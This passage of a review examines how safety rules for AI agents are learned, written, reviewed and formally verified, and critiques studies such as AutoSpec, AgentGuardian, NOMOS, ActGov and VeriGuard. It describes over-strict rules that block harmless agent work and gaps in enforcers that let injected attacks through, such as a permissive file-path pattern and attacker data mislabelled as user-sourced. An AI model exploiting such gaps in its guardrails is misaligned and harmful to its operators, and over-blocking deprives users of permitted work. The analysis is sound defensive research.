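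Ma and colleagues appear to have tested the revised rules on trajectories used for learning, although they state that they used held-out ones. The robot data contain 100 trajectories, 52 of them unsafe, and the results account for all 52. The final F1 scores of 0.980 and 0.933 also match those reported for the data from which AutoSpec learned. In the code experiment, the methods were apparently not tested on the same cases. AutoSpec's precision of 0.960 with two wrongful blocks is possible only with 48 correct blocks, so its test had 48 unsafe trajectories, whereas the figures for every other method are consistent with 38.

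A separate experiment gives a better estimate. Ma and colleagues learned rules from 70% of the trajectories and tested them on the other 30%:

| Domain | F1 on the learning cases | F1 on new cases | Precision on new cases | Recall on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.973 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| Robot | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.889 |

These scores are still good, but the robot test had only 30 trajectories. The figures are consistent with 18 unsafe trajectories, of which the rules caught 16, and 12 safe ones, of which they blocked 4. People would soon stop using a household robot that refused a third of its harmless tasks. Ma and colleagues don't report how the hand-written rules scored on the same 30 trajectories, though they probably did much worse.

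The code result may also depend on how Ma and colleagues obtained the safe trajectories. They took the unsafe ones from an existing benchmark but had GPT-5.1-Codex generate the safe ones, with instructions to mirror the unsafe categories while avoiding operations that trigger the security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from such predicates, so that instruction makes the two groups easier to separate. The model didn't follow it perfectly, since the hand-written rules still blocked 31 safe trajectories. But real users have no reason to avoid those operations, so their harmless work would probably be harder to distinguish from attacks.

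F1 also weights a miss and a wrongful block equally, even if the people accountable for the agent consider one worse. With 100 unsafe trajectories, a rule set that misses 10 and wrongly blocks none scores 0.947, while one that misses none and wrongly blocks 12 scores 0.943. AutoSpec would keep the first, although a hospital would surely prefer the second. AutoSpec breaks ties in F1 by keeping the candidate with higher precision, which again favours blocking less. An operator could replace F1 with expected loss, weighting the two errors by how serious it considers each, and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

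Ma and colleagues also asked ten practitioners, each with more than a year of experience developing or deploying machine-learning systems, to rate the rules. For each of four scenarios, the practitioners saw a trajectory, its correct label, and explanations of the decisions made by AutoSpec's rules and by the language-model classifier. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the rules higher than the classifier for ease of understanding (4.97 against 3.45), ease of modification (4.83 against 2.73) and trust (4.80 against 2.77).

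The practitioners compared rules with a classifier, so their ratings don't show that learned rules are better than hand-written ones, which have the same form and might have scored just as well. They were also experts in machine learning, not in the hazards of a particular workplace. They saw the correct label each time, so the study didn't test whether they would have noticed a wrong rule.

### Inferring constraints from what experts do

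Labelling takes time. Inverse constraint learning is meant to avoid it by inferring constraints from how experts act. It assumes that the experts pursue a known goal as well as their constraints allow. If they pass up an option that would have served the goal better, a constraint presumably forbids it.

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to deliver medicines, and an algorithm has records of the routes an experienced porter takes from the pharmacy to a ward. The porter wants to arrive quickly.

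| Route | Length | Taken by the porter | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the kitchen and the isolation unit | 40 m | Never | Some part of it is forbidden |
| Main corridor | 60 m | Always | Allowed |
| Basement | 90 m | Never | Nothing |

If R measures how well a route serves the goal and τ* is the route the porter took, the inference is:

```
R(τ) > R(τ*)   →   τ breaks a constraint
R(τ) ≤ R(τ*)   →   no conclusion about τ
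```

The porter has no reason to walk through the basement even if it is allowed, so the fact that he never does is not evidence that it is forbidden. An algorithm that treated everything he hadn't done as forbidden would leave the robot stuck whenever cleaners closed the main corridor. The survey *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work on "positive-unlabeled" learning. The name fits this situation because demonstrations give examples of acceptable actions and leave all others unlabelled.

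The algorithm can't determine from the records which part of the shortest route is forbidden. If they also showed the porter walking through the kitchen on another errand, the constraint would have to concern the isolation unit. The algorithm can also infer a constraint that doesn't exist if it assumes the wrong goal for the porter. For example, a porter who takes the main corridor because he likes to greet a colleague there would seem to be avoiding a forbidden route.

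Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, apply the idea to tasks in which the expert's choices are numbers, such as speeds and positions. They look for constraints of the form a·x ≤ b, where x is the expert's choice and a and b are unknown. If x is the best choice that such a constraint allows, it meets these conditions:

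```
∇R(x) = λ·a,   λ ≥ 0,   λ·(b − a·x) = 0
```

The gradient ∇R(x) is the direction in which the expert could still improve the result. If it isn't zero, λ can't be zero either, so the last condition requires a·x to equal b, which means the expert is exactly at the limit. For example, a driver who is late but holds a steady 30 km/h is probably obeying a limit of 30. Real demonstrations meet the conditions only approximately, so the algorithm searches for the constraint under which they come closest to doing so.

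Papadimitriou and Li report that their method tolerates noisy and imperfect demonstrations, and that it inferred less restrictive constraints than another algorithm at the same level of safety. This comparison was between two algorithms, so it does not show whether the experts could have written equally good constraints themselves.

### Rules learned from an agent's own records

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption about actions that the records don't contain. The system records an agent's tool calls during a trial period in which users give it ordinary work, then blocks any later call that falls outside the recorded patterns. One tool may follow another only if it did so in at least one recorded run. For the tools' arguments, an algorithm groups similar values, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, turns each group into a text pattern. Limits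 on numbers, such as the length of an input, come from the recorded values.

This approach can turn coincidences from the trial period into rules. In one example, a research agent is allowed to read files only between 07:33:09 and 20:25:33, because those were the earliest and latest times in the records. If a researcher started work at seven, the agent would be blocked from reading files.

The same example contains an error in the other direction. Abaev and colleagues explain that the agent may read text files only in the folders `Cars` and `AI`, but the rule uses this pattern:

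```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
```

The vertical bars separate three alternatives, and the third, `[^\s]*`, matches any text without spaces. The pattern therefore also allows `./payroll/salaries.txt` and doesn't restrict paths to two folders. As in Conseca's policy for work email, the explanation is stricter than the rule.

Abaev and colleagues tested the system on a research assistant and a computer support agent. For each, they generated 100 ordinary requests, used 60 to learn the rules, and tested them on the other 40 and on 10 misleading requests. Across both agents, the rules caught 18 of the 20 misleading requests, though with so few the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The rules also wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 ordinary requests. Half of these had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the rest involved legitimate sequences of actions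 that the records did not contain.

In six other ordinary runs, the agent made a mistake, such as inventing a file name, and the rules flagged all six. These learned rules can therefore catch an agent's own errors as well as attacks. Abaev and colleagues did not compare them with rules a person had written for the same agents.

More records make the rules tighter. With only 10 examples, the pattern for a file-writing tool accepted any text, and with 60 it was considerably narrower. But even a large collection will lack rare legitimate work, such as a report the agent prepares once a year, so the rules may block it.

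### What people still supply

All of these methods depend on human judgement about which behaviour is acceptable. AutoSpec needs labels, and Ma and colleagues suggest taking them from users who approve or reject an agent's borderline calls. Such labels would be easy to collect, but users tired of confirmations may approve almost everything. If they approve harmful deletions, AutoSpec will count the rule that blocks these deletions as too strict and add an exception. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing improper happens during the trial period, which amounts to labelling all its runs safe at once. They suggest leaving out rare inputs automatically or having IT staff review them.

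People also write the predicates, and AutoSpec would need a new one to learn an exception such as "unless a backup exists". Each rule applies to a single step, so a rule can forbid contacting an outside server after reading credentials only if a predicate tracks earlier steps. Ma and colleagues point out that the errors remaining after the last round show where a new predicate would help. A domain expert could examine these errors and identify the missing distinction for an engineer to write as a predicate.

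The choice of cases matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a hand-written rule forbids erasing a disk, and in the labelled trajectories it has only blocked the agent from erasing an empty test disk. The rule has then caused wrongful blocks and prevented no harm, so adding an exception that makes it useless would raise the score. Domain experts can prevent this by adding cases for hazards that have not yet occurred, or by specifying which rules the algorithm may not weaken.

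## Studies of people writing, reading and approving specifications

Whether experts or models produce the constraints, a person still writes, reads or approves rules. Several experiments measure how often people get these tasks wrong. Most participants were students, researchers or members of the public working on small problems, so their error rates can't be applied directly to a hospital or a bank. The experiments are more useful for showing which tasks are hard.

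### Writing rules about the order of events

Constraints on trajectories need a way to refer to time. A common formal language for this is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| always(x) | x is true now and at every later step |
| eventually(x) | x is true now or at some later step |
| x until y | y is true now or at some later step, and x is true at every step before that |

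Suppose an agent may read a file of passwords but, once it has done so, must not contact an outside server until the user approves. An engineer could write this as:

```
always( reads_passwords implies
        ( (not contacts_server) until user_approves ) )
```

A typical mistake is to leave out "always", which makes the formula apply only to the first step. An agent that begins by listing the files in a folder then satisfies the formula even if it reads the passwords at the second step and uploads them at the third.

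In LTL, `x until y` requires y to happen eventually, but many people expect it to allow for a y that never happens. If the agent reads the passwords, never contacts a server and finishes without asking for approval, it has done nothing wrong but has still violated the formula. LTL has a separate operator, "weak until", that doesn't require y to happen.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make with linear temporal logic (LTL). They did so after two of them heard a roboticist explain LTL wrongly at a research talk and nobody in the audience noticed. They asked people to translate short English sentences into LTL and LTL into English. The sentences described a panel with three coloured lights or, in the last group, a toy locomotive.

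| Group | People | Wrong when writing LTL | Wrong when reading LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 28% | 15% |
| Students thinking aloud, 2022 | 11 | 47% | 24% |

The students had attended lectures on LTL and used it in coursework, and 22 of the 29 researchers worked in formal methods, the field that studies such languages. Their most common error in writing was to omit "always" or, less often, to add it where it didn't belong. For every question, at least one answer lacked a necessary "always". Half of the students in 2021 and 9 of the 11 in 2022 misunderstood "until" in the way described above.

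Some of the errors came from ambiguous English. When a sentence said that the blue light "will turn on", some students took it to mean that the light is off now, and others did not. In 2021, 18 answers, about one in seven of the wrong ones, were correct under a reading that Greenman and colleagues had not intended. The students also lacked the software that would normally have let them test what a formula means, and they might have made fewer errors with it.

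These rates apply only to rules that need temporal operators. Most of the enforceable requirements that Hong and colleagues found needed only simple checks, but the others can still matter, for example when a theft is carried out through two calls that are each harmless alone.

The results also complicate an argument for human authorship. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that a person who writes a rule expresses an intention directly, whereas a model has to infer it, which adds uncertainty. This is convincing for simple rules, such as the paper's example of letting the agent read files in one project folder. But when a rule concerns the order of events, the person writing it has to translate the intention into logic, and trained researchers got more than a quarter of such translations wrong. A nurse without training in logic would presumably do worse.

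### Rewards that work only in the case their designer tried

People who design reward functions, the scores that an agent learns to maximise, have a related problem. Unlike a constraint, a penalty in a reward function can be outweighed by other rewards. An agent that loses one point for hitting a vase and gains five for delivering a box will hit the vase if it can't deliver the box otherwise. A constraint against hitting vases forbids this however large the gain.

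Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people design rewards for a simple game. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants scored each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues call them experts because they had studied or used reinforcement learning, but 29 were students, including seven undergraduates.

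Participants could have answered correctly by giving the agent one point whenever it wasn't hungry and nothing otherwise. All but about 3% tried to help the agent with additional rewards or penalties. One gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, on the reasonable view that this is better than being both. With those scores, the agent does best by staying at the water and drinking forever, collecting 0.3 points a step and never eating. Most participants ranked the four situations by how good each was, and only 30% mentioned how the scores would add up over time.

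Of the 30 reward functions, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The participants knew that the positions changed each time they trained an agent, but in an hour they could try only a few arrangements.

Booth and colleagues also checked whether participants had fitted their reward functions too closely to one learning algorithm. They looked at 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward function that did much better than their submission when used with at least one of three standard algorithms.

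This second problem has no close counterpart in constraints, because an enforcer doesn't learn from the rules it applies. The first does, since a rule for deleting files may work on all four folders its author tries and fail on a fifth. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) start from the observation that designers have particular scenarios in mind when they choose a reward. They propose that an agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and act cautiously in situations the designer probably didn't consider. An enforcer could do something similar by asking a person whenever a call is unlike any that the rule's author tested.

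Professionals also commonly design reward functions by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that trial and error was also used for all eight publications on self-driving cars whose authors described their process.

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) found that how a task is presented can matter as much as what people know. Fifteen participants, mostly new to AI, watched videos of a robot or a self-driving car and then specified what it should achieve, once as a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and once as a reward (a table of scores). They got 82% of the goals and 53% of the rewards wrong. Many had listed facts that were true only along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", although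 the robot puts it down before the video ends. Rani and colleagues then changed the videos to show when a fact stops being true. Among five new participants, the error rates were 27% for goals and 33% for rewards. The group is tiny, but a drop from 82% to 27% is unlikely to be chance. A domain expert who understands the hazard may therefore still write a bad rule because they misunderstood the format.

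### Firewall rules in working companies

Unlike these participants, network administrators write rules for a living. Their firewall rules resemble an agent's specification because they list which network traffic to allow or block. In 2004, Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University analysed rule sets that companies were using in their firewalls and found that many violated well-established security guidelines. He knew of no earlier published study that had measured this.

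*Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) repeated the analysis on a larger collection of rule sets for firewalls from two manufacturers. Firewalls were still poorly configured, and more complex rule sets contained more errors. In 2004, newer versions of the firewall software had seemed to be associated with fewer configuration errors, but the later data did not show this. *How to Determine Your Firewall Rule Set Complexity*, also by Wool, apparently uses the same data, which it describes as more than 80 rule sets checked for 36 kinds of error.

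The companies in the first study had paid for an audit, so their firewalls may have been worse than average. Checking rules against general guidelines also can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate exception, such as a port that a company left open for one supplier. Even so, these were rules that practitioners had written and companies were using to protect something they cared about. Practical experience evidently doesn't prevent errors in formal rules, at least when there are many of them. Complex rule sets contain more errors partly because there are more rules to get wrong, but also because rules interact. An administrator who adds a sensible rule to a long list may not notice that an earlier rule already allows the traffic the new one is meant to block.

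### Judging whether a specification is safe

Because writing rules is error-prone, one alternative is to have a program write them and a person read the result. In Greenman and colleagues' study, people made about half as many errors when reading as when writing. But the reading task only required them to paraphrase one short formula, whereas approving a specification requires judging whether everything it permits is acceptable.

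In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can interpret specifications written in temporal logic. They had found 25 papers claiming that people can do this readily, but none included an experiment in which anyone other than the paper's own authors tried to interpret the specifications produced.

Their experiment had 62 participants and used a simplified game of capture the flag, in which a blue team must fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who don't move. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification for the blue team's plans in signal temporal logic, an extension of LTL with time limits and measured quantities. In words, a specification might be "always, from step 0 to step 30, stay more than one square from every red player, and eventually, within 30 steps, reach the flag". Some plans that satisfy this specification win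 the game, but it doesn't guarantee a win, because a plan can also satisfy it without bringing the flag home.

Participants could answer that every permitted plan wins, that no plan can satisfy the specification, or that some permitted plan loses. They earned money for correct answers. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people. Random guessing would score 33%, and answering "every plan wins" each time would score about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

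Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (the correlation was 0.28), but scores varied widely among the 13 who knew the field well. Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Rick Vinter that may explain this. When a formal statement referred to familiar things, even trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reading habits and drew conclusions that the logic didn't support.

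Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Those who knew formal methods were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong.

Participants were also right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they found one winning plan. A reviewer who does this with an agent's rules will approve rules that allow harmful actions, because almost any rule also permits some good behaviour.

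In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people check specifications more carefully. The 55 participants each judged ten specifications in a similar game. Two groups had to support every answer with examples. To call a specification valid, they had to draw three routes that satisfied it and led to a win. To call it invalid, they had to draw one that satisfied it and led to a loss. For one of these groups, a program rejected routes that broke the specification.

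| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Only read the specification | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes that a program checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

Participants now had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would give 50%, and the overall accuracy of 65% can't be compared directly with the earlier 45%. The groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval for the gain from checked routes, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −6 to +16 percentage points. The exercise might therefore help somewhat, but the experiment rules out that it makes people reliable.

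Participants made some errors because they misjudged whether their routes satisfied the specification. In the group without automatic checks, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. Accurate examples could also mislead. When a specification was invalid, participants who misjudged it were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They had found good behaviour that the rules allowed and took this as a sign that the rules were safe. One participant described a better approach, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to lose and check whether the specification would let it.

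Participants in Hurley and colleagues' study did about equally well on valid and invalid specifications, so the earlier bias towards approval did not appear. Having to consider losing routes may have reduced the bias, but this doesn't explain well the results of the group that only read the specifications. Siu and colleagues found a similar bias when they reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data, so it is probably real, though its size seems to depend on the task.

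The participants in Rani and colleagues' study did far better at reading specifications. Fifteen people read a goal or a table of reward scores and chose which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. Their specifications were shorter, and the question was also much easier, because one example is enough to recognise what an agent will typically do under a specification. Approving a safety constraint requires confirming that the agent can never do anything unacceptable, which means ruling out every bad example.

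No domain experts took part in any of these reading experiments. Hurley and colleagues say that people who knew the task domain would have been more useful participants. Such people might well do better, since a ward nurse, for example, knows which failures to look for. But the game also left out the hardest part of validation, because all participants knew exactly what counted as winning. A hospital committee may still disagree about what counts as success while it reads the rules. Judging single runs is a more natural task for experts. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) builds on the premise that people who can't write temporal logic may still recognise an unacceptable run.

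### Finding hazards before anyone writes a rule

All these tasks start from a rule or an intention that somebody already has, but a specification can also fail because nobody thought of the hazard. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than errors in implementing them.

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for what such requirements should cover. In Leveson's systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts list the actions that a controller can take. For each action, they ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, take it in the wrong situation, take it too early, too late or out of order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For an agent that can order medication, the answers might include failing to renew a prescription, ordering a drug to which the patient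 is allergic, ordering before a blood test comes back, and continuing an order after the doctor has ended the treatment. Each answer could become a constraint, although an enforcer that only blocks calls can't make the agent renew a prescription.

A language model can work through such a grid quickly and without tiring, but the nurse is better at the harder task of deciding which entries describe real dangers on a particular ward. The automated hazard analysis that Hong and colleagues used for medical records shows how this division of labour can go wrong. It produced 5,138 candidate requirements, which an expert would need about 86 hours to read at one minute each. If the expert sees only the 38 that remained after sampling and condensing, she can correct those but cannot notice a serious hazard among the thousands that were dropped.

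The number of candidate hazards is a poor measure of whether a model or an expert analyses hazards better, because near-duplicates and impossible cases inflate it. A more useful comparison would have independent practitioners decide which hazards are real, then count how many the expert found, how many the model found, and how many appeared on only one list. If the lists overlap little, it would be worth paying for both. If the expert works from the model's list instead of making her own first, the comparison can't show what she would have found alone, and she may not look for hazards the model missed.

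### When the model drafts and the expert approves

Participants in the study by Siu and colleagues leaned towards approval even though they were not reviewing a proposal from an AI system. This bias is therefore different from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal even when there is good reason to reject it. A reviewer who also trusts the model that wrote a draft might lean further towards approval, though a sceptical reviewer could be less inclined to approve it.

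Hurley and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they were forced to think about a decision before accepting the AI's advice. Participants disliked these procedures, which could make it harder to get busy doctors to use them. Hurley and colleagues also cite a 2023 review of experiments by Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, in which people given explanations of AI behaviour often performed very poorly, even when they reported more understanding and trust. The practitioners who gave AutoSpec's rules 4.97 out of 5 for ease of understanding may therefore have been no better at spotting a wrong rule.

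People are less likely to review carefully when there is more to review. A draft specification needs approval only once, which is an advantage over asking users to confirm individual calls, but a long draft can tire its reader just as repeated confirmations do.

A short calculation shows what approval is worth. Let n be the number of rules in a draft, e the share that are wrong, and d the share of wrong rules that the reviewer detects and corrects. Then:

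```
wrong rules left = n · e · (1 − d)
```

As an illustration, assume a draft of 100 rules, 20 of which are wrong. These numbers are invented, and so are the detection rates:

| Share of wrong rules detected | Wrong rules left |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 30% | 14 |
| 60% | 8 |
| 90% | 2 |

Reviewers can also introduce errors. If the reviewer who detects 60% of the wrong rules also makes 5% of the 80 correct rules wrong, that adds four wrong rules, leaving 12 in total.

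Whether an expert ends up with fewer errors by reviewing a model's draft than by writing the rules herself depends on how well she writes. Suppose she would get 10 of 100 rules wrong on her own. If the model gets 20 wrong, reviewing its draft is better only if she catches more than half of the errors, assuming she adds none. If the model gets only 5 wrong, its draft has fewer errors than hers even if she approves it without reading it. People write temporal logic so badly that this could already be true for some rules. It is less likely for rules that depend on local facts. These counts also give harmless and fatal errors the same weight.

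A better draft does not always lead to a better result. Suppose a new model reduces the number of wrong rules in a draft from 20 to 10, but the reviewer, who now finds most rules correct, becomes less careful and catches only 20% of the wrong ones instead of 60%. Eight wrong rules remain in both cases.

Realistic values for e are hard to find. Wang and colleagues reported a recall of 70.96% for o1's rules, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* takes this to mean that nearly 30% of the necessary constraints were missing. But the figure is about test cases, not constraints, and Wang and colleagues probably swapped the values for recall and precision.

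The formula also leaves out rules missing from the draft, and reviewers probably notice these less often than incorrect rules. An organisation can estimate both detection rates for its own reviewers by altering some rules it knows are correct, deleting others, and counting how many of each kind of change the reviewers notice.

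## Methods for checking that a specification means what its authors intended

Because human reviewers miss so many faults, it would help if a program could do part of the checking. To do all of it, the program would need an exact definition of a correct translation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes one and calls it mutual entailment: the policy document and the formal rules must reach the same decision about every action in every situation the agent can get into. With N for the document's decision and P for the decision of the rules, this means:

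```
N(s, a) = P(s, a)   for every reachable situation s and action a
```

A program can compute P(s, a) because formal rules have only one reading, but it can't reliably compute N(s, a) because ordinary language often has several. If the document forbids sharing "sensitive" data, for example, someone has to decide whether a customer's postcode counts. A language model can make that decision but will sometimes get it wrong, so a check that relies on one can't prove its result and can only give a probability that it is correct.

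The paper suggests relaxing the criterion. Developers could fix the meaning of terms such as "sensitive" before comparing anything, restrict the document or the rules to forms that a program can compare reliably, or accept disagreement up to a set limit. It describes all three as open research problems. Fixing the meaning of the terms is work for a domain expert.

Even complete agreement would only show that the rules match the document. The airline policy offered compensation to customers who "request a modification", which left out people the airline meant to pay. Rules that followed its wording exactly would leave them out too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because the intention exists only in the user's head. Current methods therefore check for something weaker than agreement on every decision.

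### Rules that cannot work

The easiest checks look for rules that can't work, whatever their author meant. NOMOS, the system Yu and colleagues built to turn policy documents into rules, makes these checks easy because each rule names only some tools and one predicate from a fixed list. People prepare one table of which tools can make each predicate's condition true, and another of which arguments each predicate reads.

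With these tables, a program can find the rule that required authentication even before the two tools that authenticate the user. The program removes these two tools from the rule and leaves the rest in place, without using the policy document or a language model.

Yu and colleagues had a model translate each policy five times and counted the defects among all the candidate rules:

| Defect | Effect if enforced | Airline, of 79 | Shop, of 53 |
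|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | Nothing can proceed | 0 | 4 |
| It requires confirmation for tools that only read | Customers must approve every lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Its predicate reads an argument that the tool lacks | The test can't be evaluated properly | 8 | 1 |
| It waits for something that no available tool can do | The block is permanent | 5 | 0 |
| It covers all tools and can't be narrowed | It restricts unrelated work | 11 | 2 |
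| Total | | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

The program repaired some of these candidates and rejected others. It also merged duplicates and dropped candidates that appeared in fewer than three of the five translations, leaving 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules.

To test the effect of the checks, Yu and colleagues generated a new set of candidate rules and processed it once with all checks on and once with all checks off. With the checks, they got 8 rules for the airline and 4 for the shop, all able to function. Without them, they got 14 and 5, of which 8 and 3 could not function. Their test for whether a rule functions looks for the same faults that the checks remove, so the perfect score with the checks on is expected. The result without the checks is more informative, since most of the rules for both the airline and the shop were useless or harmful.

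Rules generated by a stronger model still needed checking. When Yu and colleagues used a frontier model for the airline policy, six of its 91 candidate rules referred to an argument that the tool did not have. Another rule required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools could run, but the airline has no authentication tool, so the rule would have blocked every call.

Faults like these can also make an enforcer too permissive. When the information is missing, a rule that blocks a call until a condition holds keeps blocking, but a rule that blocks a call when a condition holds lets it through. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a fault in the second kind of rule let 15 of 105 attacks succeed. The program replaced the rule's predicate with a broader one, which stopped all 15 attacks but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. The program could detect that the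 rule didn't work but had no information about which working rule the author wanted.

NOMOS also checks for most of these faults one rule at a time. If two rules each block the tool that the other is waiting for, both pass the checks and the agent gets stuck. Yu and colleagues constructed such a pair, and their system loaded it without reporting an error.

### What a solver can prove

A solver can examine all the rules together. The simplest use is to look for contradictions and rules that can never apply, as Mondl and colleagues did for their Cedar rules. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and searches for any case in which the rules would break a stated principle.

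ActGov describes every proposed tool call by a fixed set of records, such as whether the call sends something outside, where its arguments came from, and whether an approval is still outstanding. Each record has only a few possible values. Before deployment, a language model drafts rules over these records, while the principles, or invariants, are fixed beforehand. For each invariant, the solver searches for a counterexample:

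```
find r, v such that   r is a possible set of records,
                      the rules give decision v for r, and
                      r and v together break the invariant
```

Suppose the invariant forbids sending anything to a recipient taken from untrusted text, and the model drafts a rule that allows outgoing messages once the user has approved the task. The solver would return a counterexample in which the task is approved, the recipient is untrusted and the rule allows the message. The model then revises the rule. When the solver finds no counterexample to any invariant, the rules go to an administrator for confirmation.

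A search that finds no counterexamples rules out only the loopholes that some invariant covers, although Zhang and colleagues write that it guarantees the absence of "exploitable loopholes". If nobody wrote an invariant about large payments, the solver will not look for a rule that permits them. The proof also applies only to the records, not to the events they describe. A language model fills in some of the records while the agent is working, including where an argument came from. If it records an attacker's account number as having come from the user, the verified rules may allow the payment.

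Invariants that only forbid things also can't detect wrongful blocks, because rules that block everything satisfy them. Zhang and colleagues report how much ordinary work one agent completed on AgentDyn, a benchmark of long tasks in which the agent often has to follow instructions it finds along the way:

| Rules | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Developed on AgentDyn, with human review | 60.0% | 0.7% |
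| Developed on AgentDyn, no human review | 28.3–53.3%, depending on the model that drafted them | 0.4–0.7% |
| Developed on AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0% |

Rules developed on AgentDojo passed the solver but left the agent almost useless on AgentDyn. The gap between the second and third rows shows that a developer can learn little from the solver's approval about whether the agent can still do its job. It doesn't measure the value of human review, because the reviewed rules also came from a different model, more examples and more rounds of revision. Developers could add invariants for what the rules must allow, for example that the agent may always answer the user, and the solver could check those in the same way.

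Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, use proof for a different purpose. A language model turns a security request into a Python function that decides whether to allow an action. The model also writes a precondition, which must hold before the function runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. For the request "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses", a simplified version could be:

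```
precondition:    recipients is a list of email addresses
function:        allow if every recipient ends in "@company.com"
postcondition:   if the decision is "allow", no recipient
                 has any other ending
```

A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets the postcondition whenever the precondition holds. If it can't, the model gets the error and tries again. This is useful when the function is long and the postcondition short. But the model writes both from the same request, so "formally verified" here means only that the function is consistent with the model's own postcondition. If the company also uses addresses ending in `@company.co.uk`, and the model lacks this information, the two will be consistent but both wrong.

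Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only as good as the user's check that the conditions express what the user wants. Their system lists ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. When no user is available, it picks the most plausible readings itself, so any misreading passes into both the code and the conditions.

Their results suggest that the steps before the proof accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, generating a policy reduced the average attack success rate on the ASB benchmark from 53.5% to about 10%. They report that clarifying and testing the policy brought the rate to zero before the proof began, so the experiment can't show whether the proof stopped any further attacks.

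On a test of which web actions particular users may take, the verified policies from GPT-4o caught 99.0% of violations, but only 91.3% of the actions they blocked were violations. The wrong blocks may have come from errors in the code or in the language model that extracts the function's arguments from the agent's activity. On a test of access to intensive-care databases, the policies made no errors. Miculicich and colleagues also quote other researchers' results for hard-coded rules, which reached 77.5% accuracy on the web test and 81.0% on the intensive-care test, compared with 95.1% and 100% for VeriGuard.

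### Replaying recorded work

A rule can work and contain no contradictions, yet still mean the opposite of the policy it came from. In a trial with a telephone company's policy, Yu and colleagues gave their system the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The system produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the company would want to send one.

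They found the error by replaying the rule over conversations recorded before any enforcer was in place. They counted how many of the agent's calls the rule would have blocked, using only conversations in which the agent had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests, or 95.9%. Half of the successful conversations included such a request, so enforcing the rule would have made the agent useless for much of its work.

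The same system had also applied the condition about overdue bills to the tool that restores a suspended phone line. The condition refused none of the 44 calls to that tool, and Yu and colleagues kept it. The replay gives separate results for each tool because deleting the whole rule would have removed a sensible restriction.

The method flags any rule that refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs. No airline or shop rule reached this limit, though some came close. The airline's confirmation rule refused 5 of 6 bookings and 31 of 43 flight changes, mostly because the agent had made a second change after a single "yes" from the customer. A high refusal rate can therefore mean either that the rule is wrong or that the agent ignored the policy, and someone who knows the policy has to read the calls to tell which.

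Successful runs are also limited evidence, because they show only that a program accepted the final result, not that every step was permitted. After a refusal, the replay continues with the recorded conversation, whereas a live agent would try something else. One airline tool was never called in the successful runs, so the replay could not test the rule for it.

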